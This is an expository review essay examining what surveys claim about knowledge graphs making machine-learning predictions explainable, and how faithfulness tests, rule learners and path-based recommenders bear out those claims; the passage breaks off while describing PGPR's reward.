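# Knowledge graphs as tools for explainable machine learning: what the surveys claim and what the tests show

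## Knowledge graphs and what it means to explain a prediction with one

A knowledge graph is a set of facts stored as labelled links between named entities, such as people, places, films or diseases. Each fact is a triple, written (head entity, relation, tail entity), such as (Santiago, capital of, Chile). *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) traces the phrase back to at least 1972 and its present use to 2012, when Google announced its Knowledge Graph. The paper also notes that researchers still disagree about the exact definition.

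Machine-learning researchers first used knowledge graphs in the hope that extra facts would make predictions more accurate, and later used them to explain predictions too. A trained model typically computes its predictions from a very large number of learned values, none of which has a meaning that a person could look up. But the links in a knowledge graph have names, so a chain of them reads almost like a sentence. Researchers have offered such chains as the reason a system recommended a product or chose one answer over another.

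### Triples, ontologies and some graphs in use

A knowledge graph is a subset of E × R × E, where E is the set of entities and R is the set of relations. The order within each triple matters, so (Christopher Nolan, directed, Dunkirk) is a fact but (Dunkirk, directed, Christopher Nolan) is not. Many graphs follow the open-world assumption, under which a missing triple has not been recorded but may still be true.

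To support much inference, a graph needs more than triples. It needs an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations with logical rules about how they fit together. Hogan and colleagues give the example of a graph which states that Santiago is the capital of Chile. If the ontology includes the rule that all capitals are cities, a program can derive that Santiago is a city, though no one entered that fact. Rules can also make one class a subclass of another, or declare two relations to be inverses, so that (Christopher Nolan, directed, Dunkirk) yields (Dunkirk, directed by, Christopher Nolan). These rules are conventions, and some may have odd results. For example, if an event can have only one venue, the Olympics don't count as an event because they use several. The facts a program derives are also only as reliable as the triples it starts from.

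Several graphs recur in the research. DBpedia contains facts that programs extract from Wikipedia. Volunteers build Wikidata, which started in 2012 and holds over 120 million items, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase*. ConceptNet covers everyday knowledge that people rarely write down. In medicine, SNOMED CT gives clinicians a common vocabulary for recording and retrieving clinical data. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) lists tables of concepts, descriptions and relationships among its contents.

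A graph-augmented model takes facts from a knowledge graph as input along with its ordinary data. *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering* (Aglionby and Teufel, 2022) examines question-answering models of this type. One component turns the question and a candidate answer into numbers. Another does the same for a piece of ConceptNet with up to 200 entities, and a final step combines both sets of numbers to score the answer.

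### A small film graph

Three triples are enough to show most of what can go right or wrong:

- (user, liked, Interstellar)
- (Interstellar, directed by, Christopher Nolan)
- (Christopher Nolan, directed, Dunkirk)

A system uses these to recommend Dunkirk to the user. The chain from the user through Interstellar and Nolan to Dunkirk is a path of three links, or hops. A path explanation is a chain of triples, such as this one, that links the input to the prediction and that the system presents as the reason for the prediction.

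Real film graphs are far larger. *KG4RecEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines MovieLens-1M ratings of 3,498 films by 6,038 users with a graph of 77,798 entities, 49 relations and 378,151 facts. In a graph of that size, many paths may join a user to a film, so a program that shows only one has to choose which.

### How models turn a graph into predictions

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model learns to represent an entity, relation or text. For graphs, the list often has between 50 and 1,000 numbers. TransE, one of the simplest methods, learns embeddings in which the head plus the relation approximately equals the tail, h + r ≈ t. It scores a triple by the distance ‖h + r − t‖, where smaller is better. Suppose, in two dimensions, that Nolan is at (1, 2) and the relation "directed" is (3, −1). Their sum is (4, 1), so training moves Dunkirk towards that point and moves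 films that Nolan did not direct away from it. Nolan also directed Interstellar, so training moves it towards the same point, and the two films end up with similar embeddings. Hogan and colleagues treat this as a defect of TransE, which later methods try to fix. It also hides information, since two films may be close together because they share a director, an audience or both, and the distance between them does not distinguish these cases.

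Link prediction is the task of predicting triples missing from a knowledge graph. The model receives an incomplete triple, such as (user, liked, ?), then scores and ranks every candidate for the gap. Recommendation is link prediction in which the entities are users and products. To test a model, researchers hide some known triples and see how high it ranks the right answers. Zhang and colleagues mixed each hidden film with 50 that the user had not rated. Their main measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1/rank over all users, where rank is the position of the first liked film in a user's list. For three users with ranks of 1, 2 and 4, it is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. A high value means that the model puts the right films near the top, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at that ranking.

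Graph neural networks compute embeddings by passing numbers along links, which is called message passing. Johnson and Cohen (2026), in *xLightGCN*, give the one-line rule used by LightGCN, a simple recommender: H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) H⁽ˡ⁾. Here H⁽ˡ⁾ holds the embeddings after l rounds, A records which nodes are linked, and D counts each node's links. Every node's new embedding is the sum of its neighbours' old ones, each divided by the square root of the product of the two nodes' link counts. The first round brings in direct neighbours, and the second brings in neighbours of neighbours. On the film graph, Interstellar's embedding would therefore contain a share of Dunkirk's after two rounds, by way of Nolan. LightGCN's own graph contains only users and the items they chose, so the numbers pass from a user to Interstellar, then to other people who watched it, and then to Dunkirk. Most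 graph neural networks add learned weights and a non-linear step to each round, which makes it much harder to work out how much each node contributed.

Attention lets a model give some inputs more weight than others. The model computes a weight for each of a node's neighbours, usually so that the weights add up to one, and takes the weighted sum. Without attention, the neighbours count equally or according to a fixed rule. Interstellar might receive 0.7 of its new embedding from Nolan, 0.2 from the genre and 0.1 from the studio. Many systems present the 0.7 as the importance of the director to the prediction, but researchers have disputed that reading since at least 2019. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) reviews the dispute and leaves it open; one objection is that the weights encode other things besides importance.

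### Where the explanation comes from

An explanation by construction comes directly from the steps the model takes to compute its prediction. For example, if a program starts at the user, follows one link at a time and recommends the film where it stops, the path it followed is the explanation. *Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation* (Xian, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes a recommender built this way. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after the model has made its prediction.

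*Learning Heterogeneous Knowledge Base Embeddings for Explainable Recommendation* (Ai, Azizi and colleagues, 2018) describes a recommender for Amazon products that generates explanations in a separate procedure. The system first learns embeddings for users, products, brands, categories and words from reviews, and recommends the products whose embeddings best match the user's. It then searches from both the user and the chosen product, collecting the entities within a set number of hops of each. For each entity found from both sides, it uses the embeddings to estimate how probable the entity is from each side and multiplies the two probabilities. It keeps the entity with the highest score and fills in a sentence template. In the paper's example, the system tells a user called Bob that it recommends an iPad because he often buys Apple products.

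Xian and colleagues object that a path found in this way plays no part in choosing the product. They are right about the order of events, but the same embeddings pick the product and rank the paths, so the two steps are connected. Surveys disagree on how to classify such a system. Schramm, Wehner and Schmid (2024), in *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs*, divide the field much as above and warn that a post-hoc explanation is not guaranteed to match the model's reasoning. Yet they classify the system of Ai and colleagues as interpretable by design, while faulting another system, DeepPath, because its path search runs separately from the prediction. Readers have to check what a program computes first to know which type of explanation it offers.

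### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which researchers had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what caused the model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. An explanation can have either without the other. A developer looking for a fault in a model wants a faithful explanation even if it describes absurd reasoning, because that reasoning may be the fault.

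The film graph shows how the two can differ. Suppose the recommender relies on collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's taste from the choices of many other people. Most people who liked Interstellar also liked Dunkirk, and this pattern supplies 0.8 of Dunkirk's score of 0.9. Facts about directors supply the other 0.1, and the next-best film scores 0.6. A separate search then finds a path to show the user, the one through Nolan. Every triple in it is true, and the user, who admires Nolan, finds it entirely convincing. But Dunkirk would still win with 0.8 if the triples about Nolan were deleted, whereas it would fall to 0.1 without the data on other viewers. The path therefore explains very little about why the model chose Dunkirk.

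Still, perhaps the other viewers watched both films because of Nolan, and perhaps this user would too. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) presents *RecPIE*, a recommender that generates explanations to improve its own accuracy. The paper distinguishes model-side faithfulness, which means that an explanation reflects how the system reached its prediction, from user-side faithfulness, which means that it reflects the customer's own reasons for choosing. The Nolan path could have high user-side faithfulness and low model-side faithfulness. From here on, "faithfulness" alone means model-side faithfulness.

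Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation short enough to read leaves out some of the computation. For a few simple models, one can measure how much is missing. Because LightGCN only adds and scales, Johnson and Cohen could split a recommendation's score into contributions from individual nodes. In one example, a recommendation of a place to visit, the 15 largest contributors on the user's side and the 15 largest on the item's side accounted for 1.325 of a score of 1.915, or 69 per cent. Few path explanations include a measure of how much they omit.

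Plausibility still matters, but it is risky on its own. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model arrived at it. They think this combination of plausibility and unfaithfulness may be worse than any other.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Literature reviews can establish what researchers have built, in which fields, and what they say about it. A review can show whether a particular explanation is faithful only if the studies it covers tested for that. A count of papers that describe their methods as explainable measures only how common that description is.

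The way a model is built can establish, sometimes with a proof, whether a path was part of the computation. It doesn't establish how much the path contributed to the prediction, because other components may also have contributed. In the question-answering models above, the text can affect the answer separately from the graph, so Aglionby and Teufel argue that an explanation drawn from the graph alone must be incomplete. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other.

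A perturbation test alters or deletes facts in the graph and measures how the model's output changes, which can show whether a prediction depends on the graph. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an altered triple that makes "Historical Film" the director of Dunkirk. If accuracy stays about the same after many such changes, the model was not getting much from the true facts. That result applies to the model as a whole. To check a single explanation, researchers have to remove the facts it cites and compare the effect with that of removing other facts. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) uses randomly chosen links for the comparison, which guards against mistaking the effect of removing any links for evidence about the cited ones.

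Studies with people can show whether an explanation is convincing and whether it helps them make better decisions, but they cannot measure whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, and their performance would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

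Reports from practice can show whether an organisation used a graph, what it cost to maintain and which factual errors came to light. They seldom compare the system with the same system without explanations, so when staff or customers do well with it, readers cannot tell from the report alone whether the explanations helped.

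## What the surveys claim and what they counted

Most general statements about knowledge graphs and explanation come from survey articles. Researchers published at least six on the subject between 2019 and 2024. They range from essays about what graphs might do to systematic reviews, which follow a set procedure for finding and selecting papers. The surveys generally credit graphs with making models easier to understand, and some add that this does not reduce accuracy. They are more cautious about whether anyone has tested the explanations.

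### How the surveys chose their papers

Lecue (2020), in *On The Role of Knowledge Graphs in Explainable AI*, describes for each field of AI, from machine learning to robotics, what needs explaining, how researchers try to explain it, where their methods fall short and how knowledge graphs could help. Lecue explains the choice of fields but not the choice of papers. Futia and Vetrò (2020), in *On the Integration of Knowledge Graphs into Deep Learning Models*, call their article a position paper and cite the works they consider most promising. Examples chosen in these ways can illustrate an argument, but they can't show how often knowledge graphs help.

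Seeliger, Pfaff and Krcmar (2019), in *Semantic Web Technologies for Explainable Machine Learning Models*, searched more systematically. The Semantic Web is a set of standards for publishing data so that programs can combine it, and its tools include ontologies and knowledge graphs. Seeliger and colleagues searched several databases for papers that combined these tools with machine learning and explanation, screened the results by abstract and then by full text, and followed citations in both directions to find more. Their overview table lists 36 papers.

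Rajabi and Etminani (2022), in *Knowledge-graph-based explainable AI*, describe their search more fully than the other surveys do. They looked for papers from 2018 to 2021 and found 2,266 records, of which 1,581 were duplicates, books, invalid entries or non-English papers. Further filtering left 450. They cut these to 110 by reading titles and then to 40 by reading abstracts. They excluded papers on recommender systems and link prediction, which removed most work on path explanations. Every path-finding method listed in the survey by Schramm and colleagues performs one of those two tasks.

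Schramm and colleagues first asked 120 researchers in the field which papers and journals a survey should cover. They used the replies to choose search terms, found 163 publications and selected 55 for close study from their abstracts. Tiddi and Schlobach's *Knowledge graphs as tools for explainable machine learning* (2022) is also a systematic review, and compares systems from several areas of machine learning.

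Even a careful search finds only published work. If 20 teams add a graph to a model and only the ten that see an improvement write a paper, a reviewer who finds every paper will report that the graph helped in all ten cases. Search terms can make this bias worse. Rajabi and Etminani required the word "explainable" in the title or abstract, and a team whose explanations turned out badly would have had little reason to put it there. Neither they nor Seeliger and colleagues estimate how many unsuccessful attempts went unpublished.

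The surveys also draw on some of the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If a system in a shared paper gives misleading explanations, several surveys repeat the mistake. Futia and Vetrò cite nine works as promising examples of their three research challenges, and six are in the table that Seeliger and colleagues published the year before. The Amazon recommender by Ai and colleagues is in both that table and the survey by Schramm and colleagues.

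### What counts as explainable

Rajabi and Etminani asked whether knowledge graphs can make AI systems explainable. They divided this into three narrower questions about which kinds of model have used graphs, at what stage, and how. None of these covers whether the resulting explanations were good, and the review has no category for how researchers tested them. Each author classified 20 of the 40 papers, so most classifications probably depended on one reader's judgement.

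By their count, researchers used the graph before the model in 24 of the 40 papers, inside the model in nine and after training in eight, with one paper in two of these groups. Thirty papers used graphs to extract features or relations, 16 built a graph and ten used one for reasoning, again with some overlap. Health care was the largest field of application, at 43 per cent.

The large pre-model group is the hardest to connect with explanation. Rajabi and Etminani define pre-model explainability as independent of the model and applicable only to the data. Building a graph from medical records, for example, may make the records easier to understand, but it can't show what a model later did with them. In some cases they describe a benefit other than explanation. They report that Zhao and colleagues built a graph from medical records and used it in a diagnosis model to improve the model's performance.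 Rajabi and Etminani count such a system as explainable whether or not a doctor could find out why the model made a given diagnosis.

Seeliger and colleagues sorted their papers by type of machine learning and by how much of the knowledge graph's meaning each system used. For instance, they classified a system as "taxonomy" if it had a full ontology but used only its class hierarchy. They found that researchers mostly used knowledge graphs with neural networks that classify things and with embeddings. Only one paper concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

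They also noticed that some of the systems used the graph mainly for other purposes, such as making up for scarce data, with explanation as a secondary goal. Their example is a system by Choi and colleagues for predicting diagnoses. Other systems explain very little. Batet and colleagues group similar items using WordNet, a database of word meanings. This makes the groups easier to interpret, but the system doesn't explain why an item belongs to one group rather than another. So not all of the 36 papers demonstrate a working explanation.

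Schramm and colleagues sort the 55 papers they survey into those that present interpretable models and those that present separate explanation methods. They treat an interpretable model's explanations as faithful by definition, so the label is reliable only if the model was classified correctly, as their classification of the recommender by Ai and colleagues showed.

Inconsistent naming also makes the counts less reliable. In *Combining Machine Learning and Semantic Web*, Breit, Waltersdorfer and colleagues (2023) compared authors' names for their data with a fixed set of definitions. Almost half of the resources called knowledge graphs fitted a more specific type, such as a thesaurus or an ontology. A search for "knowledge graph" will therefore miss some similar systems described with another word, and a rising count may partly reflect the term becoming more fashionable.

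### Hypotheses that later authors report as findings

Many of the surveys' claims are explicitly hopes. Tiddi and Schlobach write "we hypothesise" before suggesting that graphs could help to provide "more meaningful, insightful and trustworthy explanations". After reviewing the systems, they list understandability, reactivity and accuracy as strengths, and difficulty handling noise and extracting knowledge efficiently as limitations. Their review also takes a broad view of explanation. According to Schramm and colleagues, it includes methods that justify a decision by reasoning independent of the model's own process. Plausible explanations could therefore improve understandability even if they are unrelated to what the model did.

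Lecue mostly writes about what graphs could do, such as giving a model's data more structure or replacing groups of branches in a large decision tree with single named concepts. In computer vision, Lecue says that connecting meaning to a network's internal units is still an open challenge. Lecue claims much more firmly that explanation "will increase acceptance and user trust", but cites no study to support this.

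Futia and Vetrò describe knowledge graphs as "natively developed to be explainable". This is a reasonable description of the graph itself, since anyone can read the triple (Interstellar, directed by, Christopher Nolan). But once a neural network has turned that triple into a list of numbers, the names are no longer visible in the calculation. Futia and Vetrò propose restoring the connection through knowledge matching, which links a network's inputs, internal units and outputs to entities or classes in a graph. They present this as a challenge for future research, and so do Seeliger and colleagues.

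Futia and Vetrò's other two challenges concern the people who receive explanations. One is to use the vocabulary of a particular discipline, so that a biologist can follow an explanation without knowing about machine learning. The other is to let people question a system. Futia and Vetrò cite a program by Wang and colleagues that turns questions about a picture into searches of DBpedia, and a fashion recommender by Liao and colleagues that accepts feedback on concepts people can understand. Seeliger and colleagues had already named the fashion recommender as an exception among the systems they reviewed, most of which offered fixed explanations and little interaction.

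Other researchers have cited some of these hopes as findings. In a position paper, Futia and Vetrò wrote that graphs provide a useful backbone for several kinds of reasoning, from checking consistency to inferring causes. Rajabi and Etminani describe that paper as a study in which graphs "were used as a backbone" for those kinds of reasoning, though their own criteria excluded articles about general ideas. Seeliger and colleagues began their review from the premise that Semantic Web tools are interpretable and allow reasoning, then asked how such tools could help to explain machine learning. Rajabi and Etminani report this premise as one of the review's results and leave out the doubts that Seeliger and colleagues raised about evaluation.

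*xpSHACL* (2025), which presents a tool for explaining why data in a graph fails a validity check, also cites Rajabi and Etminani's four categories of use as "demonstrating the broad utility of this approach". The categories show that researchers have used graphs in several ways. They don't show whether the graphs were useful, because the review did not record what happened when people relied on the explanations.

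Claims can also become stronger in a specialised field. *Biomedical Knowledge Graph* (2025), a survey of medical and biological applications, states that explanatory paths "significantly enhance the reliability of new knowledge" because they display real associations between biological entities, which allows experts to understand the reasoning fully. If a model predicts that a drug will treat a disease, and a path runs from the drug to a protein and from the protein to the disease, an expert can check both links. This is valuable, but both links may be correct even if the drug doesn't work, and the model may have reached its prediction in another way. The survey supports its statement with examples of systems that display such paths, which is much easier than making a prediction more reliable.

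### The claim that explainability costs no accuracy

Many researchers expect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, because the most accurate models are often the most complex. Futia and Vetrò call this a well-known problem in AI. Seeliger and colleagues think the systems they reviewed show how to overcome it. They write that in these systems "explainability is not raised at the cost of performance", and that many of them match or beat the best results available for their task. They also conclude that background knowledge often makes predictions more accurate.

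Other surveys support the claim more weakly. Tiddi and Schlobach list accuracy as a strength. Schramm and colleagues include it in their definition of comprehensible AI, which "makes a black box AI model transparent without decreasing its performance". That definition states a goal, so it isn't evidence that the methods achieve it. For models interpretable from the start, Schramm and colleagues ask only that accuracy be close to the state of the art.

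Seeliger and colleagues' review relies on the results that each system's designers reported. It gives no accuracy figures and doesn't count how many systems improved. Designers choose their own data and the models they compare against, and a new system often differs from those models in several ways. If it has both a graph and a larger neural network, an increase in accuracy could come from either.

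A further difficulty is that a graph can affect accuracy in two opposite ways. It gives the model more information, which should help, but if the model must also be explainable, that requirement may limit how it can use the information, which may hurt. Yan and colleagues, whose system for medical images is in the review, used an ontology to expand the label "right mid lung" into "right lung", "lung" and "chest". These extra labels gave the model more to learn from, which could improve accuracy without explaining anything.

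Suppose three film recommenders are tested on 100 users. The first has no graph and puts a film the user likes at the top of the list for 30 of them. The second has a graph, can use it in any way, and succeeds for 38. The third has the same graph but can recommend only films it reaches by following a path in the graph, and it succeeds for 34. The third system's designers can truthfully say that their explainable system beats the one without a graph. But requiring it to follow paths reduced the number of successes by four, which they would discover only by building the second system.

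The detailed findings of Schramm and colleagues suggest that explainability brings a real loss of accuracy in some methods and a small one in others. One early method, PRA, takes random walks through a graph and learns which types of path tend to join two entities. It produces rules that people can read, but embedding methods such as TransE later overtook it in link prediction accuracy. Later rule-learning systems, including AnyBURL and SAFRAN, reached state-of-the-art accuracy on large graphs. INK, which describes each entity by a list of readable yes-or-no features, performs about as well as two opaque methods. These results give good reason to reject the idea that an explainable model must always be less accurate. Testing the stronger claim that explainability causes no loss of accuracy requires comparing otherwise identical models.

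This kind of comparison can also show whether the graph itself caused a gain. Researchers can remove the graph or replace its facts with false ones while keeping everything else the same. Some experiments of this type contradict the surveys' optimistic claims about accuracy.

### How often researchers tested the explanations

Seeliger and colleagues found that "only few authors go beyond a subjective assessment" of their own systems. They give four examples of researchers who did. Bellini and colleagues and Musto and colleagues ran studies with users. Jiang and colleagues measured how few features their medical model relied on, which indicates how easy the model is to read. Their measure took into account how the features were grouped in a hierarchy of diagnoses.

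The fourth example, by Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *KG4RecEval*), reports a number that could be mistaken for a test of faithfulness. Their system predicts missing links and supports each prediction with similar cases. It predicts that the German Empire took part in the First World War because Erich Ludendorff was a commander in that war and commanded for the German Empire. It offers the Falklands War, Margaret Thatcher and the United Kingdom as a similar case. The researchers measured the reliability of an explanation by the number of similar cases in the graph. A high number shows that the pattern is common, but not that the model used it to make the prediction.

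Seeliger and colleagues question the fidelity, called faithfulness in this report, of two systems. The first, Dedalo, explains groups of items formed by another program. It searches a knowledge graph for properties that the items in a group share, and it works with any grouping program because it doesn't examine how that program operates. If the program had grouped some films by length, Dedalo might find that most of them had British directors. This could be true without being the reason the program grouped them.

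The second, ExpLOD, explains recommendations made by another program. It looks up the recommended items and the items the user liked in a source such as DBpedia, ranks the properties that connect them, and writes a sentence about the highest-ranked ones. Two recommenders might suggest Dunkirk to the same user for different reasons, one because of the director and the other because of what similar viewers watched. ExpLOD would have the same liked and recommended films in both cases, so it could not tell the reasons apart. Seeliger and colleagues conclude that future systems must ensure that their explanations are true to the underlying model, so it is hard to read their review as proof that graphs have already solved the problem.

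They also found that researchers usually designed explanations to justify correct predictions. One exception was Alirezaie and colleagues, who used an ontology to explain an image classifier's mistakes. This gap matters because people most need a faithful explanation when the system is wrong. A system that can convincingly justify any output may make errors harder to notice.

Five years later, Schramm and colleagues still found no established way to compare explanation methods for knowledge graphs. They write that researchers regularly leave open which method reflects a model's behaviour more accurately. Most of the separate explanation methods they reviewed were not made for knowledge graphs and ignore the names and directions of the links. Even interpretable models seldom present their reasoning in a user-friendly way, and understanding it takes expertise in machine learning. This need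 for expertise counts against the common assumption that people will understand a model's reasoning if its parts have readable names.

The largest set of counts comes from a mapping study by Breit and colleagues, which records the features of many papers without judging the quality of their results. They searched four digital libraries in November 2020, found 1,986 different papers from the previous decade and selected 476 that combined machine learning with Semantic Web resources. Many of the systems in these papers were not meant to be explainable, so the counts cover more than explainable machine learning.

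Breit and colleagues judged 445 of the 476 systems, or 93 per cent, to be of low or probably low maturity, meaning that they were scripts, prototypes or systems with too little information to tell. Only eight were stable systems in professional use. Nearly all the papers described the data (96.6 per cent) and measures (95.8 per cent) used for evaluation, but only 49.6 per cent named the software used and 18.7 per cent the computing equipment. Breit and colleagues checked whether this information was present but did not try to reproduce the results.

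These figures concern how well a system performs its task, such as classifying a text or completing a graph. Breit and colleagues did not count tests of explanations, so the 95.8 per cent does not show how many researchers measured faithfulness. The closest figure is for provenance, a record of where a result came from. Only three papers described a system that could capture it. One system calculated how much each input contributed to a prediction, another recorded the source of each triple, and the third recorded what human experts had entered.

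The study also gives some idea of how much of a graph's meaning the systems used. In 289 papers, researchers used complex structures that combined several relations, while in 43 they used only the labels of entities or relations and ignored how these were connected. Only 29 papers combined machine learning with logical reasoning (20 papers) or formal queries (nine). About 94 per cent of the systems used neither, although the ability to derive new facts by explicit rules is one of the main reasons for expecting graphs to make AI explainable.

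### The claimed benefits and their support

The table sets out the main benefits, including those that the authors present as hypotheses or definitions.

| Claimed benefit | Surveys that state it | Kind of support they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that are easier to understand | Tiddi and Schlobach; Futia and Vetrò | A summary of the reviewed systems; an argument that people can read the symbols in a graph |
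| More trust | Tiddi and Schlobach; Lecue | A hypothesis; an assertion without a cited study |
| No loss of accuracy, or a gain | Seeliger and colleagues; Tiddi and Schlobach; Schramm and colleagues | Results reported by each system's designers; a summary of the reviewed systems; part of a definition |
| Explanations faithful to the model | Schramm and colleagues, for interpretable models only | The way the models are built |
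| Explanations that people can question or correct | Futia and Vetrò | Two working systems and plans for a third |
| More reliable new knowledge in biology and medicine | *Biomedical Knowledge Graph* | Examples of systems that display paths |
| Uses before, during and after the training of a model | Rajabi and Etminani | Counts from 40 papers, with no measure of benefit |

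## Models that predict through the graph: paths, rules, attention and constraints

Schramm and colleagues treat an interpretable model's explanations as faithful because of how the model works. The more of the model's computation an explanation covers, the more justified this is. Four techniques make a knowledge graph part of the computation, and their explanations differ widely in how much of it they cover.

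Of these four methods, learned rules explain the most about a model's prediction. In the simplest systems, a rule and its success rate determine the whole score. Path search explains less, since a path shows how the model found an answer but not everything that ranked it first. Attention weights come third because they are only one of the factors that determine a score. Logical constraints explain the least, because they exclude impossible answers and the rest of the model chooses among the possible ones.

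### Rules with a counted success rate

A rule learner searches a graph for regularities and writes them as if-then statements. Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, describe AnyBURL, which starts from random walks. Suppose it picks the triple (Anna, religion, Catholic) and finds a second route between the same two entities, because Anna is Maria's child and Maria is also Catholic. It replaces the names with variables to get a general rule:

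religion(X, Y) ← child of(X, A), religion(A, Y)

The arrow points from the conditions to the conclusion. If X is a child of A, and A has religion Y, then X has religion Y.

AnyBURL then checks the rule against the training graph. A rule's support is the number of correct predictions it makes there, and its confidence is the support divided by its total number of predictions. Suppose the conditions hold for 100 pairs of a person and a religion, and the graph contains the predicted triple for 80 of them. The support is then 80 and the confidence is 0.8. On large graphs, AnyBURL estimates the confidence from a sample.

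The program also keeps narrower versions of a rule, which may be more reliable. In an example with invented figures, Meilicke and colleagues give a confidence of 0.8 to the rule that people speak the official language of the country they live in, and 0.95 to the rule that people who live in Germany speak German.

AnyBURL scores each candidate answer by the highest confidence among the rules that predict it. For the query (Peter, religion, ?), suppose Peter's mother is Catholic. The family rule predicts Catholic with confidence 0.8, while rules about his country of birth predict Catholic with 0.6 and Lutheran with 0.3. Catholic therefore scores 0.8 and Lutheran 0.3. Catholic's score comes entirely from the family rule, so an explanation that cites his mother's religion and the 80 cases in 100 where the rule holds fully explains that score.

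It also shows what would happen if the facts changed. Without the triple about his mother, the score for Catholic would fall to 0.6 and still be the highest. So to explain why one answer beat another, the system has to show the best rule for each answer and any weaker rule that would have led to the same result.

A complete explanation of the score can still mislead people about the world, because the rule records a pattern in the graph, and that pattern depends partly on what the graph leaves out. *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (Eiter, Soldà and Xia, 2026) compares ordinary confidence with PCA confidence, which allows for missing facts. PCA confidence counts a predicted religion as wrong only if the graph lists a different religion for that person, on the assumption that the list is then complete. Suppose 12 of the 20 apparent failures concern people with no recorded religion. PCA confidence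 ignores those 12, so the rule's score rises from 80/100 to 80/88, or 0.91.

Rules can also have high confidence for trivial reasons. Meilicke and colleagues give the example of a rule that X is married to Y if X and B have the same son and B's spouse is Y. If B can be the same person as X, the rule often just repeats that X's spouse is Y. AnyBURL therefore requires different variables to stand for different entities. In a test on a graph of English words, only 215 of 2,004 apparently strong rules still looked strong under this requirement, and the share of test queries with the right answer ranked first rose from 0.739 to 0.938.

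Eiter and colleagues also report that rule learners often produce millions of rules, far too many for an expert to review. A person can check the rule behind one prediction but can't read the whole model. The researchers tested AnyBURL with only the 1 per cent of rules that had the highest support. On WN18RR, a graph of English words, this lowered the mean reciprocal rank only from 0.496 to 0.483 and left about 700 rules, which an expert could read. On FB15k-237, a graph of general facts about people, places and films, it lowered the measure from 0.332 to 0.295 and still left about 60,000 rules.

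Keeping the rules with the highest PCA confidence worked much worse. On WN18RR the measure fell to 0.058, because many of these rules were nearly always right but hardly ever applied. The rules that were kept could produce the correct answer to only 6.2 per cent of the test queries. So the rules that look most convincing individually may account for very little of what a model can do.

### Rules extracted from a network

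Differentiable rule learners learn numerical weights, as neural networks do, and a separate program then turns the weights into rules. These rules look just like AnyBURL's, but they may not match the model that makes the predictions.

One such learner is DRUM (Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues, 2019). It learns a weight for every relation at each step along a path, multiplies the weights along each path between two entities, and adds up the results for all the paths. Its developers asked people to read the extracted rules in order and mark the first wrong one. They also found that, for both "wife" and "son", two of the top three rules from an earlier system, Neural LP, were wrong. One of them implied that anyone's brother is also their son. These checks measure how plausible the rules are, not how faithfully they reflect the way the model makes its predictions.

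Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, tested whether the rules extracted from a model match its predictions. They call a set of rules sound if the model makes every prediction that the rules make, on any data, complete if the rules make every prediction that the model makes, and faithful if it is both. When they extracted rules from DRUM in the usual way, the rules produced less than 7 per cent of the model's predictions and left the rest unexplained.

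This happens because DRUM adds up paths, so its predictions can depend on how many there are. In one example, a DRUM model predicts that Alice has flu only if she has been in contact with at least two flu patients. The rule "if a contact has flu, Alice has flu" would apply after contact with just one, when the model would not predict flu. Ordinary rules of this kind can't express such a threshold, and the researchers proved that for some DRUM models no set of them is faithful.

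Rules that can require two contacts to be different people solve the problem in principle, but the number of combinations grows so quickly that extracting a full set is hard in practice. For a single fixed graph, the researchers extracted rules that account for all of a model's predictions, taking under three minutes on each of their test graphs. They warn that these rules may be hard to interpret because they contain many conditions.

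They also built a restricted version, MMDRUM, which takes the strongest path instead of adding paths together. Because it can't count paths, a program can extract a faithful set of ordinary rules from it. Comparing DRUM with MMDRUM comes close to the test missing from the surveys, which would compare similar models with and without a restriction that makes them explainable. Measured by F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true facts the model finds, DRUM did better on nine of 13 test graphs, MMDRUM did better on three, and they tied on one. The size of the gap varied widely. On the four graphs taken from FB15k-237, the two models were within two points of each other, but on one small graph of facts from the web, DRUM scored 85.4 and MMDRUM 31.9.

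Extracting rules from learned weights remains a problem for newer systems. *GLIDR* (2025) presents a differentiable learner whose rules can have more varied shapes than a single chain. It tests several extraction methods and finds that none works best in every case. If the choice of method changes the rules, then the rules partly reflect that choice as well as what the model learned.

### Paths that a recommender walks

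PGPR, the recommender by Xian and colleagues, presents the path it followed as the reason for a recommendation. Before it follows any paths, it learns embeddings in much the same way as TransE. From these it computes how well an item i suits a user u:

f(u, i) = (u + r) · i + b

Here r is the embedding of the relation between users and the items they choose, and b is a number learned for each item. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

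The path search uses reinforcement learning, and three definitions set up the task:

- The state consists of the user, the entity the program has reached and the most recent part of its route.
- An action follows one link to an entity the program has not visited, or stays in place. The program considers at most 250 actions at each step, and it uses the embeddings to choose them.
- The reward comes after the last step. It is zero if the program has not stopped at an item. Otherwise it is f(u, i) divided by the user's highest score for any item, with negative values set to zero.

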